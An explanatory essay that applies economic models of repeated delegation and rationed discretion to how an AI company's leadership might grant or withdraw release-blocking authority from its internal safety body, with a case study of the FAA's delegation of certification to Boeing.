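The best contract delays permanent rewards and punishments as long as possible. Both cost the principal money when she delivers them. While they are still only promises, she can take back part of a reward after an unfavourable choice, or part of a punishment after a favourable one. This motivates the agent just as well and costs her nothing. Once rewards or punishments do begin, they are permanent, whereas in the kind of equilibrium that Green and Porter described in 1984, the parties alternate between phases of reward and punishment. Powell calls the delay backloading in Kellogg Insight's *How the Wrong Team Can End Up with Too Much Power* (2017), and recommends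 it for both rewards and punishments.

Backloading can occur even when the agent has no private information. In *The Demand and Supply of Favours in Dynamic Relationships*, Forand and Zápal (2017) study a relationship in which both parties see every project as it arrives. The principal still asks the agent for favours early and does favours for him late.

Money would help only if the principal and the agent could each pay the other. In another benchmark from the 2014 draft, the agent pays B at the start of each period and gets B − b back as a bonus whenever he chooses the principal's favourite. The cooperative regime then lasts for ever if the parties are patient enough, but few employees would pay for their jobs. If only the principal can pay, Li and colleagues find that bonuses don't improve on the contract without money. A promise of freedom transfers value from the principal to the agent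 without reducing the total, since both favourites have a total payoff of 2.5. It also gives the principal something she can take away later.

When things go well in this model, the agent ends up with full discretion but without the principal's trust. She begins by trusting him to consider her interests. If he does so often enough, she keeps her promise to give him complete freedom, even though she knows he will ignore her interests from then on.

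Putting the bad years last is a problem when the decisions concern AI models. The formal model assumes the same stakes in every period, so a principal who discounts the future minds a loss in year ten less than the same loss in year one. But if later AI models are more dangerous than earlier ones, the company stops making good use of its safety body's knowledge at about the time that knowledge is most valuable. Leadership may still find the bargain worthwhile if it discounts heavily, but people outside the company bear part of the risk and have less reason to discount those later years.

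### An honest agent can lose his power

Under the best contract, the agent never cheats. During the cooperative phase, he recommends the principal's favourite whenever it is available. The principal knows this because she knows his incentives under the contract. When she lowers his balance, she is therefore punishing him even though she knows he told the truth.

The principal has to punish the agent for unfavourable choices even when she infers that he was honest, because he would stop being honest if she excused them for that reason. The punishment does not reflect his character or competence.

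An honest agent's chance of ending up with complete freedom can be poor. A balance of 1.25 is worth as much to him as getting his own favourite half the time and the principal's the other half. But the principal's favourite is unavailable 60% of the time, so an honest agent will on average overdraw the account. If he starts from 1.25, he has about a one in five chance of ending up with complete freedom, and otherwise he ends up restricted. If he starts from 1.29, the balance the principal prefers, his chance of freedom is about two in five.

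In the AI company, a run of dangerous models would use up the safety body's authority even if it had judged every one correctly, while a run of safe models would add to it. Suppose the company moves into riskier research and p falls from 0.4 to 0.2, but nobody adjusts the rule. The body now has to object to eight releases in ten, so it loses authority faster than before, just when leadership most needs to hear its objections.

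A company could soften the result by checking afterward whether a broad release had been available, perhaps by paying a second team to repeat the tests for some releases. It could then punish the body only for blocking a safe model, as in the benchmark where the principal can see everything.

### Agreement and accuracy

In the formal model, changes in the agent's authority depend only on whose favourite project he recommended, not on how the project turned out. He loses power for recommending his own favourite even when it was the best project available to both of them. Kellogg Insight seems to describe a judgement on results instead, saying that the manager takes power away if a recommendation "turns out not to benefit the company".

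A safety body under this rule would gain authority by clearing releases and lose it by objecting to them. Two bodies that judged every model correctly would end up with different amounts of power if one had tested more safe models.

The model also leaves out dishonest agreement, a danger that matters a great deal for AI. The agent can't recommend the principal's favourite option when it isn't available, so his agreement with her is always honest. But a safety body can clear an AI model that is unsafe. Whether the rule would tempt it to do so depends on how leadership sets the reward.

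In the example, clearing a release gives the body extra future power worth exactly 0.5 in today's payoff, which equals what it gives up today by clearing a safe model. Suppose it could also clear an unsafe model, and that it values an unsafe broad release at 0.8 instead of 1. It would then object, because objecting gives it 1.5 and clearing gives it only 1.3 (0.8 plus 0.5). A reward of exactly 0.5 is too small to make the body clear an unsafe model if it values an unsafe release even slightly less than a safe one.

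Real companies can't measure these payoffs, so a leadership that wanted to be sure safe models were cleared would set the reward a little high. At 0.75, the body would clear the unsafe model in this example, since 1.55 is more than 1.5. An unsafe release may also not harm the body at all, perhaps because the harm falls on other people or appears after its members have left. The body would then value safe and unsafe releases equally and would clear both for any reward above 0.5.

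In *Relational Influence*, Rantakari (2016) explains that Li and colleagues can make power depend only on past recommendations because their principal never learns how good the advice was. In Rantakari's model, the principal does learn this, provided she follows the advice. The agent recommends projects that are either good or mediocre, and he wants her to approve all of them. If she approves a project that he called good and it turns out to be mediocre, she stops trusting him.

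In Rantakari's model, the agent's influence still depends on what he says. He gains influence by admitting that a project is mediocre, and loses some when he calls a project good and the principal turns it down, because nobody will ever find out whether he was right. But his influence keeps rising and falling for as long as the relationship lasts. The permanent endings in Li and colleagues' model may therefore be less likely where leadership can check the advice it takes.

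Applying this to safety bodies requires care because their bias is usually the reverse. Rantakari's agent always wants to go ahead, and the principal learns the truth by going ahead. A safety body usually wants to hold back, and if leadership follows that advice, it may never learn whether the release would have caused harm. Leadership would therefore learn most about whether the body's advice was right when that advice was to proceed.

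Some principals want agreement more than information. Delgado-Vega and Schneider (2024) model a principal who influences which of two rival agents holds power. She first tries to keep out the agent whose views are further from hers. Once he has gained power anyway, she supports him in exchange for more moderate policies. A company would make a similar trade if it let a strict safety body keep its position in exchange for fewer objections.

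### An agent who wants power later

The principal rewards the agent with future authority, so her promises work only if he values the future enough. The most she can offer for a choice that favours her is permanent freedom, worth 1.5 a period from the next period on, and the worst she can threaten is to leave him with nothing. The difference between these outcomes must be at least as large as the 0.5 he gains today by choosing his own favourite. This requires δ/(1 − δ) × 1.5 to be at least 0.5, so δ must be at least 0.25. Below that, no promise about future authority can make him cooperate even once.

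A threshold of 0.25 is low, but staff turnover could bring a safety body's effective δ down to it. If its members have a δ of 0.9 and no interest in what happens after they leave, their effective δ is 0.9 times the chance of still being there at the next release. It falls below 0.25 once that chance is under about 28%. Members have a higher effective δ if they care about later models even after they leave, or if they expect their careers to depend on the body's standing.

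Turnover among agents did no harm in *Relational Delegation*, but here a promise of future power means little to somebody who will leave before using it. A company could try to attach the balance to the body instead of its members, so that each new head of safety inherits the authority the last one earned, but the departing head would then be working for a reward that goes to somebody else.

### A principal who keeps her word

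An agent with permanent freedom offers the principal only his own favourite project, which is worth 1.0 a period to her. Li and colleagues explain that she goes on accepting it because, if she refuses, both parties stop putting in effort and she gets nothing in that period or any later one. This holds even if she is impatient, because the punishment starts at once. Powell similarly told Kellogg Insight that a manager who goes back on her promises leaves the employee with no reason to consider the firm's welfare, or even to stay.

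This argument depends on how well the principal can manage without the agent. In the 2017 model, the only project she can choose without him is the default, which is worth nothing. In the 2014 draft, she can choose a safe project worth a to each of them, where a is larger than b but smaller than B. She would then rather take the decision back than leave the agent free, and only the threat that he will quit stops her. If he quits, she gets the payoff a only once and nothing afterwards. She therefore keeps a promise of permanent freedom as long as b is at least (1 − δ)a.

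With a = 1.2 and δ = 0.9, the principal keeps her promise because doing so is worth 1.0 to her, while breaking it is worth 0.12 if the agent then quits. If he would stay, she would break it at any δ, since she would get 1.2 in every period instead of 1.0. He might well stay, because he also gets 1.2 from the safe project and nothing if he quits.

An AI company's leadership is in a stronger position than the principal in either version. It can launch a model over the safety body's objection and may profit from the launch for a long time. The body can threaten to resign or stop testing, but the threat works only if leadership would find it hard to replace the staff or to sell a model they had refused to assess. The more easily leadership can do without the body, the less the body can rely on a promise of permanent authority in return for cooperating now.

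The principal's threat to restrict the agent forever may also not be credible. Under permanent restriction, the principal earns 0.6 a period and the agent earns 0.4. If they agreed to start again at a balance of 1.25, she would earn about 1.16 and he would earn 1.25. Both would gain, so both have a reason to renegotiate. An agent with permanent freedom already earns 1.5, so he would refuse any such offer.

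The two endings therefore differ in how well they would survive renegotiation. The agent keeps the power he has gained unless the principal breaks her word, but the two of them can agree to restore power he has lost. However, if a safety body expects leadership to forgive it eventually, it has less to fear from recommending its own favourite every time, which makes the cooperative phase harder to sustain from the start.

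## When granted power persists and when it is withdrawn

In the basic model, a principal who has given her agent full freedom never learns exactly what she is missing. Her position looks worse if a better project becomes available and she can see it. Li and colleagues add such a project in their online appendix and find that she may leave it unused because of her earlier promises to the agent.

### A better project that everybody can see

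In each period, a new project appears with probability q. Both parties can see it, and it stays available from then on. It pays the principal more than B. It pays the agent at most b, but more than his average payoff under restricted empowerment. Like every other project, it fails unless both put effort into it.

With the earlier payoffs (B = 1.5, b = 1, p = 0.4) and δ = 0.9, suppose the new project yields 1.6 for the principal and 0.6 for the agent. At the AI company, this project might be a cheap new safeguard that makes a broad release acceptable for every model, although the safety body would still prefer tighter restrictions.

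A principal who owes the agent nothing adopts the new project immediately and permanently, since no other project gives her as high a payoff. If she has promised him permanent freedom, worth 1.5 a period to him, she can deliver it only by accepting his favourite project every time. She therefore continues to get 1.0 a period, even though everyone can see that the new project would give her 1.6.

A promise to punish can also rule out projects that would benefit both the principal and the agent. An agent with a balance of 0 must get nothing in every period, so the principal can't adopt a project that would give him 0.6.

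The principal could have foreseen that a clearly better project might appear, and promised the agent freedom to decide unless one did. The model allows such exceptions, but they make freedom less valuable as a reward. If the chance of a new project is 1% a period, the exception reduces the value of freedom from 1.50 to about 1.43. If the chance is 5%, the value falls to 1.22. To motivate the agent as strongly as before, she would have to give him more freedom before the new project appears.

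Whether that is a good trade depends on when freedom is cheaper for her to give. Before the new project appears, moving from cooperative empowerment to full freedom costs her 0.2 a period (1.2 falls to 1.0) and gives the agent 0.2 (1.3 rises to 1.5). Each unit of reward costs her one unit. Once the new project is there, leaving him free costs her 0.6 and gives him 0.9, so a unit of reward costs her only 0.67. She would rather pay at least part of what she owes in the cheaper form, which means letting him keep some power after everyone has seen the better option. If the new project paid her more than 1.9, the comparison would go the other way and she would want the exception. (The numbers are an illustration, but Li and colleagues' proof rests on the same kind of comparison.)

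They prove that if the new project is unlikely to appear and only moderately better for the principal than her own favourite, then after some histories she does not switch to it completely when it arrives. For example, she might use it only in periods when her favourite is unavailable. They also prove that if the new project is unlikely to appear and the parties are impatient, then after some histories she never switches to it.

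The second part covers a narrow range of cases. It doesn't apply to the example with the payoffs used here, because the proof requires a δ below about 0.31 and another assumption of the extension requires a δ of at least 0.49. I would put more weight on the finding that earlier promises can delay or dilute a change than on the finding that they can block it forever.

### How much the Sears catalogue proves

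The usual example is the mail-order catalogue of Sears, the American retailer. In Kellogg Insight's account, the catalogue once brought in a huge part of the company's revenue, and the division that ran it gained more power every year until leadership could no longer overrule it. By the early 1990s the catalogue was losing a lot of money, and analysts had argued for years that Sears should invest in its shops instead. Powell says that even Sears eventually knew the catalogue was bad for the company.

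This is thin evidence for the model. Li and colleagues mention Sears in one sentence of their 2014 draft, citing a single 1991 source, and Kellogg Insight tells the story without figures. Neither documents a promise to the catalogue division or shows that the division had earlier put the company's interests ahead of its own. Without those two facts, the story is equally consistent with executives being slow to act or hoping that sales would recover.

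Some details also fit the model badly. In the model, the principal can't carry out the new project unless the agent puts effort into it, but Sears could have closed the catalogue and spent the money on shops without help from the people who ran it. Sears did eventually close the catalogue, so the case can at most illustrate a delay. Chang and Harrington (2003), in *Competition, Consumer Search, and Organizational Structure*, also report that Sears responded to declining performance in the 1980s by centralizing. They aren't discussing the catalogue, but their account makes Sears an odd example of a head office that couldn't take back control.

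Apple in the 1990s, another example in the 2014 draft, is closer to the model in one respect, because the company couldn't design computers without engineers. Li and colleagues quote a 1999 account by Sull of the engineers who had designed Apple's most successful computers. When computers became a commodity and Apple needed to cut costs and work faster, these engineers refused to change how they worked. Since Apple depended on engineers, their refusal had the same force that withheld effort has in the model. But this is also an anecdote, and nobody has measured what the engineers believed they had been promised.

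### A new deal or a new agent

In the example, the principal and the free agent can't agree on a new deal, because she would gain 0.6 a period from the new project and he would lose 0.9. Even if the model allowed payments, her gain would be too small to compensate him.

If a new project were worth 2.1 to her instead, she would gain 1.1, more than enough to compensate him for the 0.9, and only the ban on payments would prevent an agreement. Real companies pay people to leave. If the Sears catalogue was losing as much money as Kellogg Insight suggests, the company could probably have afforded generous terms for the managers who ran it. The ban on payments therefore matters more in this extension than in the basic model.

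Replacing the agent is a more serious possibility, which the model rules out by giving the principal only one agent. In the 2014 draft, either side can end the relationship in any period, and for some parameter values the principal does so to punish the agent, but both then get nothing. If she could instead hire an equally well-informed agent the next day at no cost, she would dismiss the free agent when the new project was available and earn 1.6 instead of 1.0. Even without the new project, she could start again with a newcomer and earn about 1.16.

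Agents would expect the principal to dismiss whoever earns permanent freedom, so her promise of it would be worth very little to them. An agent who had been giving up 0.5 each time he chose her favourite project would stop choosing it, and the sacrifices he had already made would gain him nothing.

The principal could still get cooperation without ever increasing an agent's power. The following calculation uses the model's payoffs and is not one of Li and colleagues' results. Suppose she dismisses an agent with a probability of 5.6% whenever he recommends his own favourite. At δ = 0.9, this is just enough to make him recommend hers when it is available. She loses nothing by carrying out the threat, because a dismissed agent's replacement is just as good. She earns 1.2 in every period, more than under the best contract with a single agent, and nobody becomes entrenched.

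The agents are worse off. Each earns 1.3 a period until he is dismissed and nothing afterwards, so his discounted average is only 1.0, compared with about 1.29 under the best contract with a single agent. Even an agent who always cooperates is dismissed through bad luck after thirty periods on average. Under the same scheme, a safety body would face a one in eighteen chance of dismissal each time it objected to a release, however sound the objection.

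Whether granted power persists or is withdrawn depends on how easily the principal can replace the agent. An agent whose knowledge takes years to acquire is closer to the irreplaceable agent that Li and colleagues describe.

### Two rivals and a principal who can't choose freely

Many principals have a second agent available but only partly control which of the two holds power. The rivals model mentioned earlier covers this case. In each period, one of two agents sets a policy between 0 and 1. The ally wants 0 and the opponent wants 1, while the principal's ideal is below ½. She can influence the odds of who leads but can't guarantee the outcome. Whoever leads also receives a fixed benefit from being in power.

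If the game were played once, the leader would choose his own ideal policy, so the principal would back her ally as strongly as possible. She begins the repeated game the same way, because backing the opponent before he has held power would gain her nothing. He has not yet had a policy to moderate.

But she can't keep the opponent out of power forever. Suppose her support can raise or lower an agent's chance of leading by up to 30 percentage points from one half. Even if she fully supports the ally, the opponent still leads in one period out of five on average. The first time he leads, she offers to support him from then on if he chooses a policy close to hers.

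Suppose the principal and her ally both have an ideal policy of 0, the benefit of being in power is 1, and the discount factor δ is 0.9. By moderating completely, the opponent gives up 1 today. From the next period onwards, he leads 80% of the time instead of 20%, which is worth 0.6 a period to him. He loses 0.2 a period on policy, because the policy is now always 0 instead of being 1 in a fifth of periods. The net gain of 0.4 a period is worth 3.6 today, more than the 1 he gives up, so he accepts. The principal gets her ideal policy in every period, though the opponent is now in power most of the time.

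She doesn't go back to excluding him, since he would then have no reason to stay moderate. The opponent has to keep moderating to keep her support, so his power lasts for a different reason from that of Li and colleagues' free agent, who has already done everything he was going to do for the principal.

The bargain gets harder when the ally's views also differ from the principal's. If the difference is small, she can hold him to her preferred policy without rewarding him directly, because departing from it would cause him to lose the benefit of the opponent's moderation. If the difference is larger, she has to support the ally too, which leaves less support to offer the opponent, who then moderates less. A principal near the middle may even prefer having both rivals to having only the ally, as long as they interact often enough, because competition restrains the ally.

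The principal's promises also have to be believable. When she agrees completely with her ally and can't commit, she can get either the whole bargain or none of it. A principal nearer the middle can still promise some support and get some moderation in return.

### Taking power back for a while

In *The Political Economy of Indirect Control* (2012), Padró i Miquel and Yared study a principal that repeatedly takes power back for a time. The principal is a government that relies on a local ruler to prevent riots, crime or tax evasion. Their historical cases include Rome's client states and the Chechen wars, so withdrawing power in their model involves soldiers.

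In each period the government either stays out or intervenes. If it stays out, the ruler privately decides whether to work hard at keeping order, and a disturbance of some size follows. Large disturbances are more likely if he hasn't worked hard, but they can also be bad luck, and the government can't tell which it was. If the government intervenes, it keeps order itself and chooses how much force to use, and more force hurts both sides.

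If the ruler and the government met only once, the ruler would have no reason to work, and the government would take over with as little force as possible. In the repeated game, he works because a very large disturbance can trigger an intervention. The government expects him to have worked, so an intervention punishes him for what it believes was bad luck. Li and colleagues' principal similarly reduces the balance of an honest agent.

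The intervention ends because the government can't commit to using costly force forever. It accepts the cost only because it expects the ruler to work hard again afterwards. If it failed to intervene, he would stop working in all later periods. Padró i Miquel and Yared show that a government that could commit would make the intervention permanent, because that threat would give the ruler the strongest reason to work.

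This is also why harsher interventions have to be shorter. A simplified calculation, with numbers that are not from the paper, shows how. Suppose cooperation is worth 1 a period more to the government than running things itself with minimal force. Force of intensity i costs the government i² a period and the ruler i. After the intervention, cooperation resumes for good. At δ = 0.9, the harshest interventions that the government would be willing to carry out are these:

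| Length of intervention (periods) | Greatest credible intensity | Total discounted harm to the ruler |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 3.0 | 3.0 |
| 3 | 1.6 | 4.4 |
| 7 | 1.0 | 5.0 |
| 20 | 0.4 | 3.3 |

The worst punishment the government can credibly threaten is an intervention of intermediate length. A short intervention can be brutal but is soon over, and a very long one has to be so mild that it does little harm. The government wants to threaten the worst credible punishment because a harsher threat lets it intervene less often while still keeping the ruler at work.

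Padró i Miquel and Yared also find that interventions become more intense if keeping order becomes harder for the ruler, if using force becomes easier for the government, or if disturbances become more damaging. Only the first change also makes interventions more frequent and unambiguously shorter. They find that allowing the government to pay the ruler does not alter these dynamics.

The difference from Li and colleagues is whether the principal would continue the punishment if she expected no later benefit from it. Restricted empowerment can last forever because it doesn't depend on a promise. Heavy force leaves the government worse off than minimal force would, so it is worthwhile only if the government expects to be better off later.

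For an AI company, the equivalent question would be how much its leadership suffers after taking release decisions away from the safety body. If leadership can manage well enough alone, it has no incentive in either model to return those decisions, but it does have a reason to return them if it must rebuild the body's testing work at great expense.

### The FAA and Boeing

The US Federal Aviation Administration (FAA) has delegated safety work to the aircraft maker Boeing, taken part of it back, and then returned that part. Under a programme called Organization Designation Authorization, the agency lets approved companies do certification work on its behalf, including issuing airworthiness and production certificates (FAA, 2025). An airworthiness certificate confirms that an aircraft is safe to operate, and issuing it is the last stage of production. The FAA (2026) describes the people who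 do this work at Boeing as an independent group within the company that represents the agency.

In the models' terms, the FAA is the principal and Boeing's unit is the agent. The unit knows the planes better than the FAA does. It belongs to a company that wants to deliver them, so its bias is towards release, the opposite of a safety body's.

| Date | What changed |
|---|---|
| 2019 | The FAA stops Boeing issuing airworthiness certificates for the 737 MAX, following the Lion Air and Ethiopian Airlines crashes |
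| 2022 | The FAA does the same for the 787, because of production quality problems |
| 1 June 2025 | A three-year renewal of Boeing's overall delegation takes effect |
| 29 September 2025 | Boeing and the FAA begin issuing certificates in alternating weeks, for some 737 MAX and 787 planes |
| 20 July 2026 | Boeing resumes issuing certificates for all 737 MAX and 787 planes |

The FAA took back a specific task for specific planes. The Spokesman-Review's *FAA returning ticketing authority to Boeing for 737 MAX, 787 planes* describes the 2019 decision as revoking Boeing's right to approve individual MAX planes. That task is separate from approving the design, which a plane must match to get a certificate. The FAA renewed Boeing's overall delegation four months before it was ready to return the authority to issue certificates.

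The FAA also restrained Boeing by limiting MAX production to 38 planes a month in January 2024, according to CAPA's *US FAA to allow limited delegation to Boeing for airworthiness certificates* (2025). A principal who can limit both an agent's discretion and his output doesn't have to rely on only one of them when she distrusts him.

The FAA returned part of the authority in September 2025. It said that a review of Boeing's production quality had given it enough confidence to do so, and that sharing the work would free its inspectors to spend more time in the factory. There they would watch critical stages of assembly, check that mechanics followed the approved design, and observe whether employees could report safety problems without fear of retaliation. In July 2026 the FAA returned the rest, saying that over eight months it had seen comparable production quality whether Boeing or the agency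 issued the certificates. It continues to inspect, audit and monitor Boeing.

Alternating weeks let the FAA compare Boeing's certifications with its own. Both were certifying the same kinds of planes over the same months, so noticeably worse findings in Boeing's weeks would have given the FAA reason to suspect lenient certification. Neither the principal in Li and colleagues' model nor the government in Padró i Miquel and Yared's has such a comparison. But Boeing knew which weeks were its own and that the FAA was watching, so the results are weaker evidence of how it will behave once the FAA is watching less closely. Eight months is also a short time to detect rare failures, and the FAA's announcement reports the conclusion without the underlying figures.

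The sequence looks most like the temporary withdrawals in the models. Two crashes triggered the first withdrawal, much as a very large disturbance triggers intervention in Padró i Miquel and Yared's model. Part of the reason for ending it also resembles theirs, since certifying every plane used up inspectors whom the FAA wanted elsewhere. But in their model, intervention would end even if the government learned nothing about the ruler, whereas the FAA says it acted on evidence about quality. The FAA was also protecting passengers, which would justify taking over the certificates even if this did not affect Boeing's incentives.

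The withdrawals lasted about six years for the MAX and three for the 787 before Boeing regained even part of its authority. In 2024, the FAA's restriction on the MAX could easily have looked permanent. Five years of restriction is therefore weak evidence that a restriction will last forever, and a safety body's recent loss of a power is also weak evidence that the loss is permanent.

The Boeing case shows little sign of the entrenchment that Li and colleagues describe. Boeing had done certification work for the FAA, but the FAA still took back the job of issuing certificates, probably because it had inspectors who could do it. A principal who can do the agent's job herself, even slowly and at some cost, doesn't depend on his goodwill.

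The Boeing case is a poor guide to safety bodies in one important way, because the delegate leaned towards release. When such a delegate makes a serious mistake, a plane may crash, and everyone knows that something has gone wrong. Taking power back from it then adds caution, whereas an AI company that takes power back from its safety body removes caution, and can do so without any comparable event. An AI company that certified its own models on a regulator's behalf would be a closer counterpart to Boeing.

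None of these models includes the three-year renewal. Boeing's delegation runs out in 2028 unless the FAA renews it again. The FAA could then withdraw the delegation entirely by letting it expire, without first having to show that Boeing had done anything wrong.

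## Why discretion may be rationed and shrink

The FAA took work back from Boeing after two crashes. *Repeated delegation* (Lipnowski and Ramos, 2020) models an agent who eventually loses authority without making any mistake. The principal rewards his restraint by letting him have some projects that she doesn't want, but she can credibly promise only a limited number of them.

### An agent who wants every project

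In each period of the model in *Repeated delegation*, the principal either freezes project adoption or delegates it. If she freezes it, both parties get a payoff of zero. If she delegates, the agent sees whether the period's project is good or bad and decides whether to adopt it. The principal prefers a good project to none and none to a bad one, but the agent wants to adopt every project.

Suppose one project in ten is good. A good project is worth 2 to the principal and 3 to the agent, while a bad one is worth -1 to her and 1 to him. An agent with complete freedom adopts every project, so the principal gains an average of 0.2 per period from good projects and loses 0.9 on bad ones, a net loss of 0.7. If the two met only once, she would not let him adopt any projects, and the firm would miss the good ones.

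In a long relationship, the principal can offer the agent future projects in return for restraint now. Lipnowski and Ramos show that the best arrangements take the form of a "Dynamic Capital Budget" with two regimes. The budget below follows from the rules of their game, but the numbers and the simplified account are illustrations that do not come from their paper.

### What restraint earns and adoption costs

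Let x be the agent's balance, measured in projects. If he passes over a project, his balance becomes x/δ. If he adopts one, it becomes (x − 1)/δ. Adopting a project subtracts one project from the balance, and at δ = 0.9 the rest earns 11% interest, as in Li and colleagues' model.

These rates make the agent just willing to pass over a bad project. If he adopts it, he gets 1 today, but his next balance is 1.11 lower than if he had passed. A unit of balance is worth 1 to him when he has it, so losing 1.11 next period is equivalent to losing 0.9 × 1.11, or 1, today. With a good project he gets 3 and loses the same 1, so he adopts it. The principal never has to check which kind he adopted, because both reduce his next balance by the same amount.

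The agent's total expected payoff is 2 plus his balance. The 2 is his profit on good projects. In one period in ten he gains 3 at a cost of 1, which is worth 0.2 a period, or 2 in total at δ = 0.9.

### The largest reward she can promise

At a balance of 10, the agent could adopt a project in every period and never run out, since (10 − 1)/0.9 = 10. The principal would then lose 0.7 a period. She can always get zero by freezing adoption forever, so nobody would believe her if she promised the agent permanent freedom.

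The principal keeps a promise only if the rest of the relationship is worth at least zero to her. All future good projects are worth a discounted total of at most 2 to her, so she can tolerate bad projects with a discounted total of at most 2. The agent would then get 3 from the good projects and 2 from the bad ones, for a total of 5. That total is 2 plus a balance of 3, so no balance above 3 is credible. The actual cap is slightly lower, at about 2.9, because the agent won't be able to adopt good projects forever.

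When an agent's balance is near the cap, it can't grow by the full interest. He then loses less than 1 by adopting a bad project, so he adopts any project that arrives. The principal foresees this and accepts it as the reward for his earlier restraint, because without that reward he would have had no reason to hold back.

The path below starts from a balance of 2 and includes an unlucky run of good projects.

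| Period | Project | What the agent does | Balance afterwards |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | Bad | Passes it over | 2.22 |
| 2 | Bad | Passes it over | 2.47 |
| 3 | Bad | Passes it over | 2.74 |
| 4 | Bad | Adopts it, because interest would take him past the cap | 1.94 |
| 5 | Good | Adopts it | 1.04 |
| 6 | Bad | Passes it over | 1.16 |
| 7 | Good | Adopts it | 0.17 |
| 8 | Good | Adopts it | −0.92 |

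### The strict regime

Once the balance falls below zero, a strict regime begins. In the example, the principal freezes adoption for about six periods, until the balance is back at zero. She then delegates again, but each adoption now leads to a freeze of about eight periods. A bad project isn't worth such a long wait, so the agent adopts only good ones.

The strict regime is permanent because a balance of zero earns no interest. However long the agent waits for a good project, his balance never becomes positive again, so he never gets another bad project as a reward. The firm now misses about four good projects in ten because they arrive during a freeze. In the 2018 version of their paper, Lipnowski and Ramos connect this to the life cycle of organisations, in which a mature organisation earns less revenue at a higher yield. The example fits, since the strict regime has fewer projects and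 all of them are good.

The agent will eventually reach this ending, because four good projects in a row exhaust his balance even from the cap, and such a run is certain to occur in an endless relationship. But an agent who has reached the cap can expect to stay in the lenient regime for dozens of periods.

The agent's early periods are riskier. The principal's own payoff is highest if she starts him at a balance of about 0.7, less than one full project. From there, there is a 34% chance that a good project in one of the first four periods puts him straight into the strict regime. She takes that risk because a larger starting balance would mean more bad projects later.

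The strict regime is also open to renegotiation. At a balance of zero, the principal can expect a total of 1.33 and the agent 2, but starting again at 0.7 would raise these totals to 1.57 and 2.7. The permanent restriction in Li, Matouschek and Powell's model has the same weakness.

### Why one agent ends up free and the other does not

In Li and colleagues' model, the principal also rewards the agent with control, but the agent can end up with permanently more discretion. This is probably because their principal would rather leave the agent completely free than end the relationship, while the principal in *Repeated delegation* would rather end it. Neither paper makes this comparison, but one could test the explanation by changing the parameters in each model.

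In the earlier example of Li and colleagues' model, the principal keeps her promise of permanent freedom because the agent's favourite project still gives her a payoff of 1 each period. If the project gave her −0.5 instead, she would refuse it. The agent would expect this, so permanent freedom could no longer serve as a reward.

In *Repeated delegation*, the opposite change would make a promise of permanent freedom credible. If a good project were worth 10 to the principal instead of 2, a free agent would bring her 0.1 a period on average, so she would rather leave him free than freeze adoption forever. But once the value reached 9, her break-even point, delegating would no longer hurt her, and she could hardly threaten to freeze adoption.

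The explanation therefore holds in both directions, but only for the best final outcome the agent can reach. It doesn't explain why he may also end up restricted. That happens in both models because the principal has to treat bad luck and greed the same way.

Whether leadership can promise a safety body lasting power depends on what the body could do with it. A body that could only tighten the restrictions on each release might be worth keeping even if it always went further than leadership wanted, and leadership could then promise it lasting power. If a body could block launches and blocked every one, the company would have nothing new to sell. Leadership would rather have no safety body than one that did this, so it could offer the power to block launches only in limited amounts. On this reading, a power to restrict releases is more likely to become permanent than a power to block them.

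### What stronger commitment changes

Lipnowski and Ramos contrast their result with models in which the principal has more power to commit and saves the agent's rewards for late in the relationship. If the principal in the example could sign a binding contract, the account would no longer need a cap. An agent with a balance of 2.9 who passed over the next twelve projects would reach a balance of 10 and could adopt everything from then on. The contract would require the principal to allow this even though she would regret it.

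Commitment changes the possible endings much more than the principal's payoff. In the example, it raises her expected total by less than 1% if she chooses the starting balance. Being able to promise big rewards is worth little to her at the outset because they come so late and so rarely.

In *Dynamic Allocation without Money*, Guo and Hörner study a principal who can commit but can't use payments. In each period she decides whether to give the agent one unit of a good. Only he knows whether his current value for it is high or low, and that value helps predict the next one. She can implement the best rule by giving him a "quantified entitlement", the number of units he may claim in a row. An earlier version, *Dynamic Mechanisms without Money* (2015), found that the agent may eventually get either no units or one every period. The allocation becomes less efficient over time, which wouldn't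 happen if the two could pay each other.

Counting units in a row makes sense when needs persist. An agent who needs a unit today will probably need one tomorrow, so he cares how long he can keep claiming. The agents in Guo and Hörner's model and in *Repeated delegation* both draw on a limited budget, but only a principal who can commit can let the budget grow until it no longer constrains the agent.

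In Martellini and Menzio's model of hiring by a biased agent, delegation can also end permanently. The principal rewards or punishes the agent by changing the probability that she takes hiring away from him. Once she has taken it away, she hires every applicant because she lacks the agent's information.

### Paying for honest advice

The principal in *Repeated delegation* tolerates bad projects to reward the agent for restraint. In Rantakari's *Relational Influence*, the principal approves mediocre projects too often for a similar reason, since her agent then loses less by being honest.

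Suppose an approval is worth 1 to the agent. If the principal always rejects projects that the agent admits are mediocre, he loses 1 with each admission, and she has to make up for it with future influence. If she approves four in ten of them, he loses only 0.6 on average. (These numbers are illustrative and not from Rantakari's paper.) She may therefore approve a project that both of them know is mediocre so that the agent will advise her honestly about the next one, though an outsider might think she had been careless.

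### A spending account with audits

So far the principal has been unable to check the agent's claims. *Optimal Dynamic Capital Budgeting* (Malenko, 2018) adds an audit. A division manager privately learns which investment projects are available and how good they are, and she enjoys spending money whether or not a project deserves it. Headquarters can pay a fixed cost to learn the truth about any project.

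The best mechanism gives the manager a spending account that headquarters replenishes over time. She finances small projects from it as she likes. If she thinks a project deserves an investment above a set threshold, she passes it to headquarters, which audits it and pays for it in full if the audit confirms her claim. If the claim is false, headquarters punishes her.

Headquarters doesn't deduct an audited project from the manager's account. It deducts other projects only because it has no other way to discourage overspending, and an audit removes that need. Headquarters audits large projects because paying for them from the account would use up much of the balance and distort later decisions, while an audit costs the same whatever the project's size. For this reason, Malenko finds that auditing a large enough project is worthwhile even when the manager could easily afford it from her account.

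The replenishment rate matches the manager's discount rate, as the 11% interest in the earlier example matches a δ of 0.9. At that rate, the manager divides a given budget between present and future projects as headquarters would.

Malenko assumes that headquarters can commit to the whole mechanism, and his basic model also assumes that audits are always right. When several kinds of audit are available, headquarters uses more accurate and more expensive ones for larger projects, and shares the cost of medium-sized projects with the manager. If headquarters can observe and verify how projects turn out, the replenishment also depends on the manager's results, so her discretion depends on how well she has judged her projects as well as how many she has asked for.

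### A limited number of holds

An AI company could use the same kind of account to ration holds, which are decisions by the safety body to stop a release. This idea applies the economists' models, but none of them published it as a finding.

Adopting a project now means holding a release. The project is good if the model is dangerous and bad if the model was safe to release. When leadership freezes adoption, it releases models on schedule whatever the body thinks. Payoffs are measured relative to releasing on schedule. For leadership, a justified hold is worth 2 because it prevents harm, and a needless hold is worth −1. The body values a justified hold at 3 and a needless one at 1. One model in ten is dangerous.

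A body with unlimited holds would hold every model, but one with an account lets safe models through until it gets close to the cap, because each needless hold uses up power it could use later. This works even if leadership doesn't understand the test results, because leadership only needs to count the holds.
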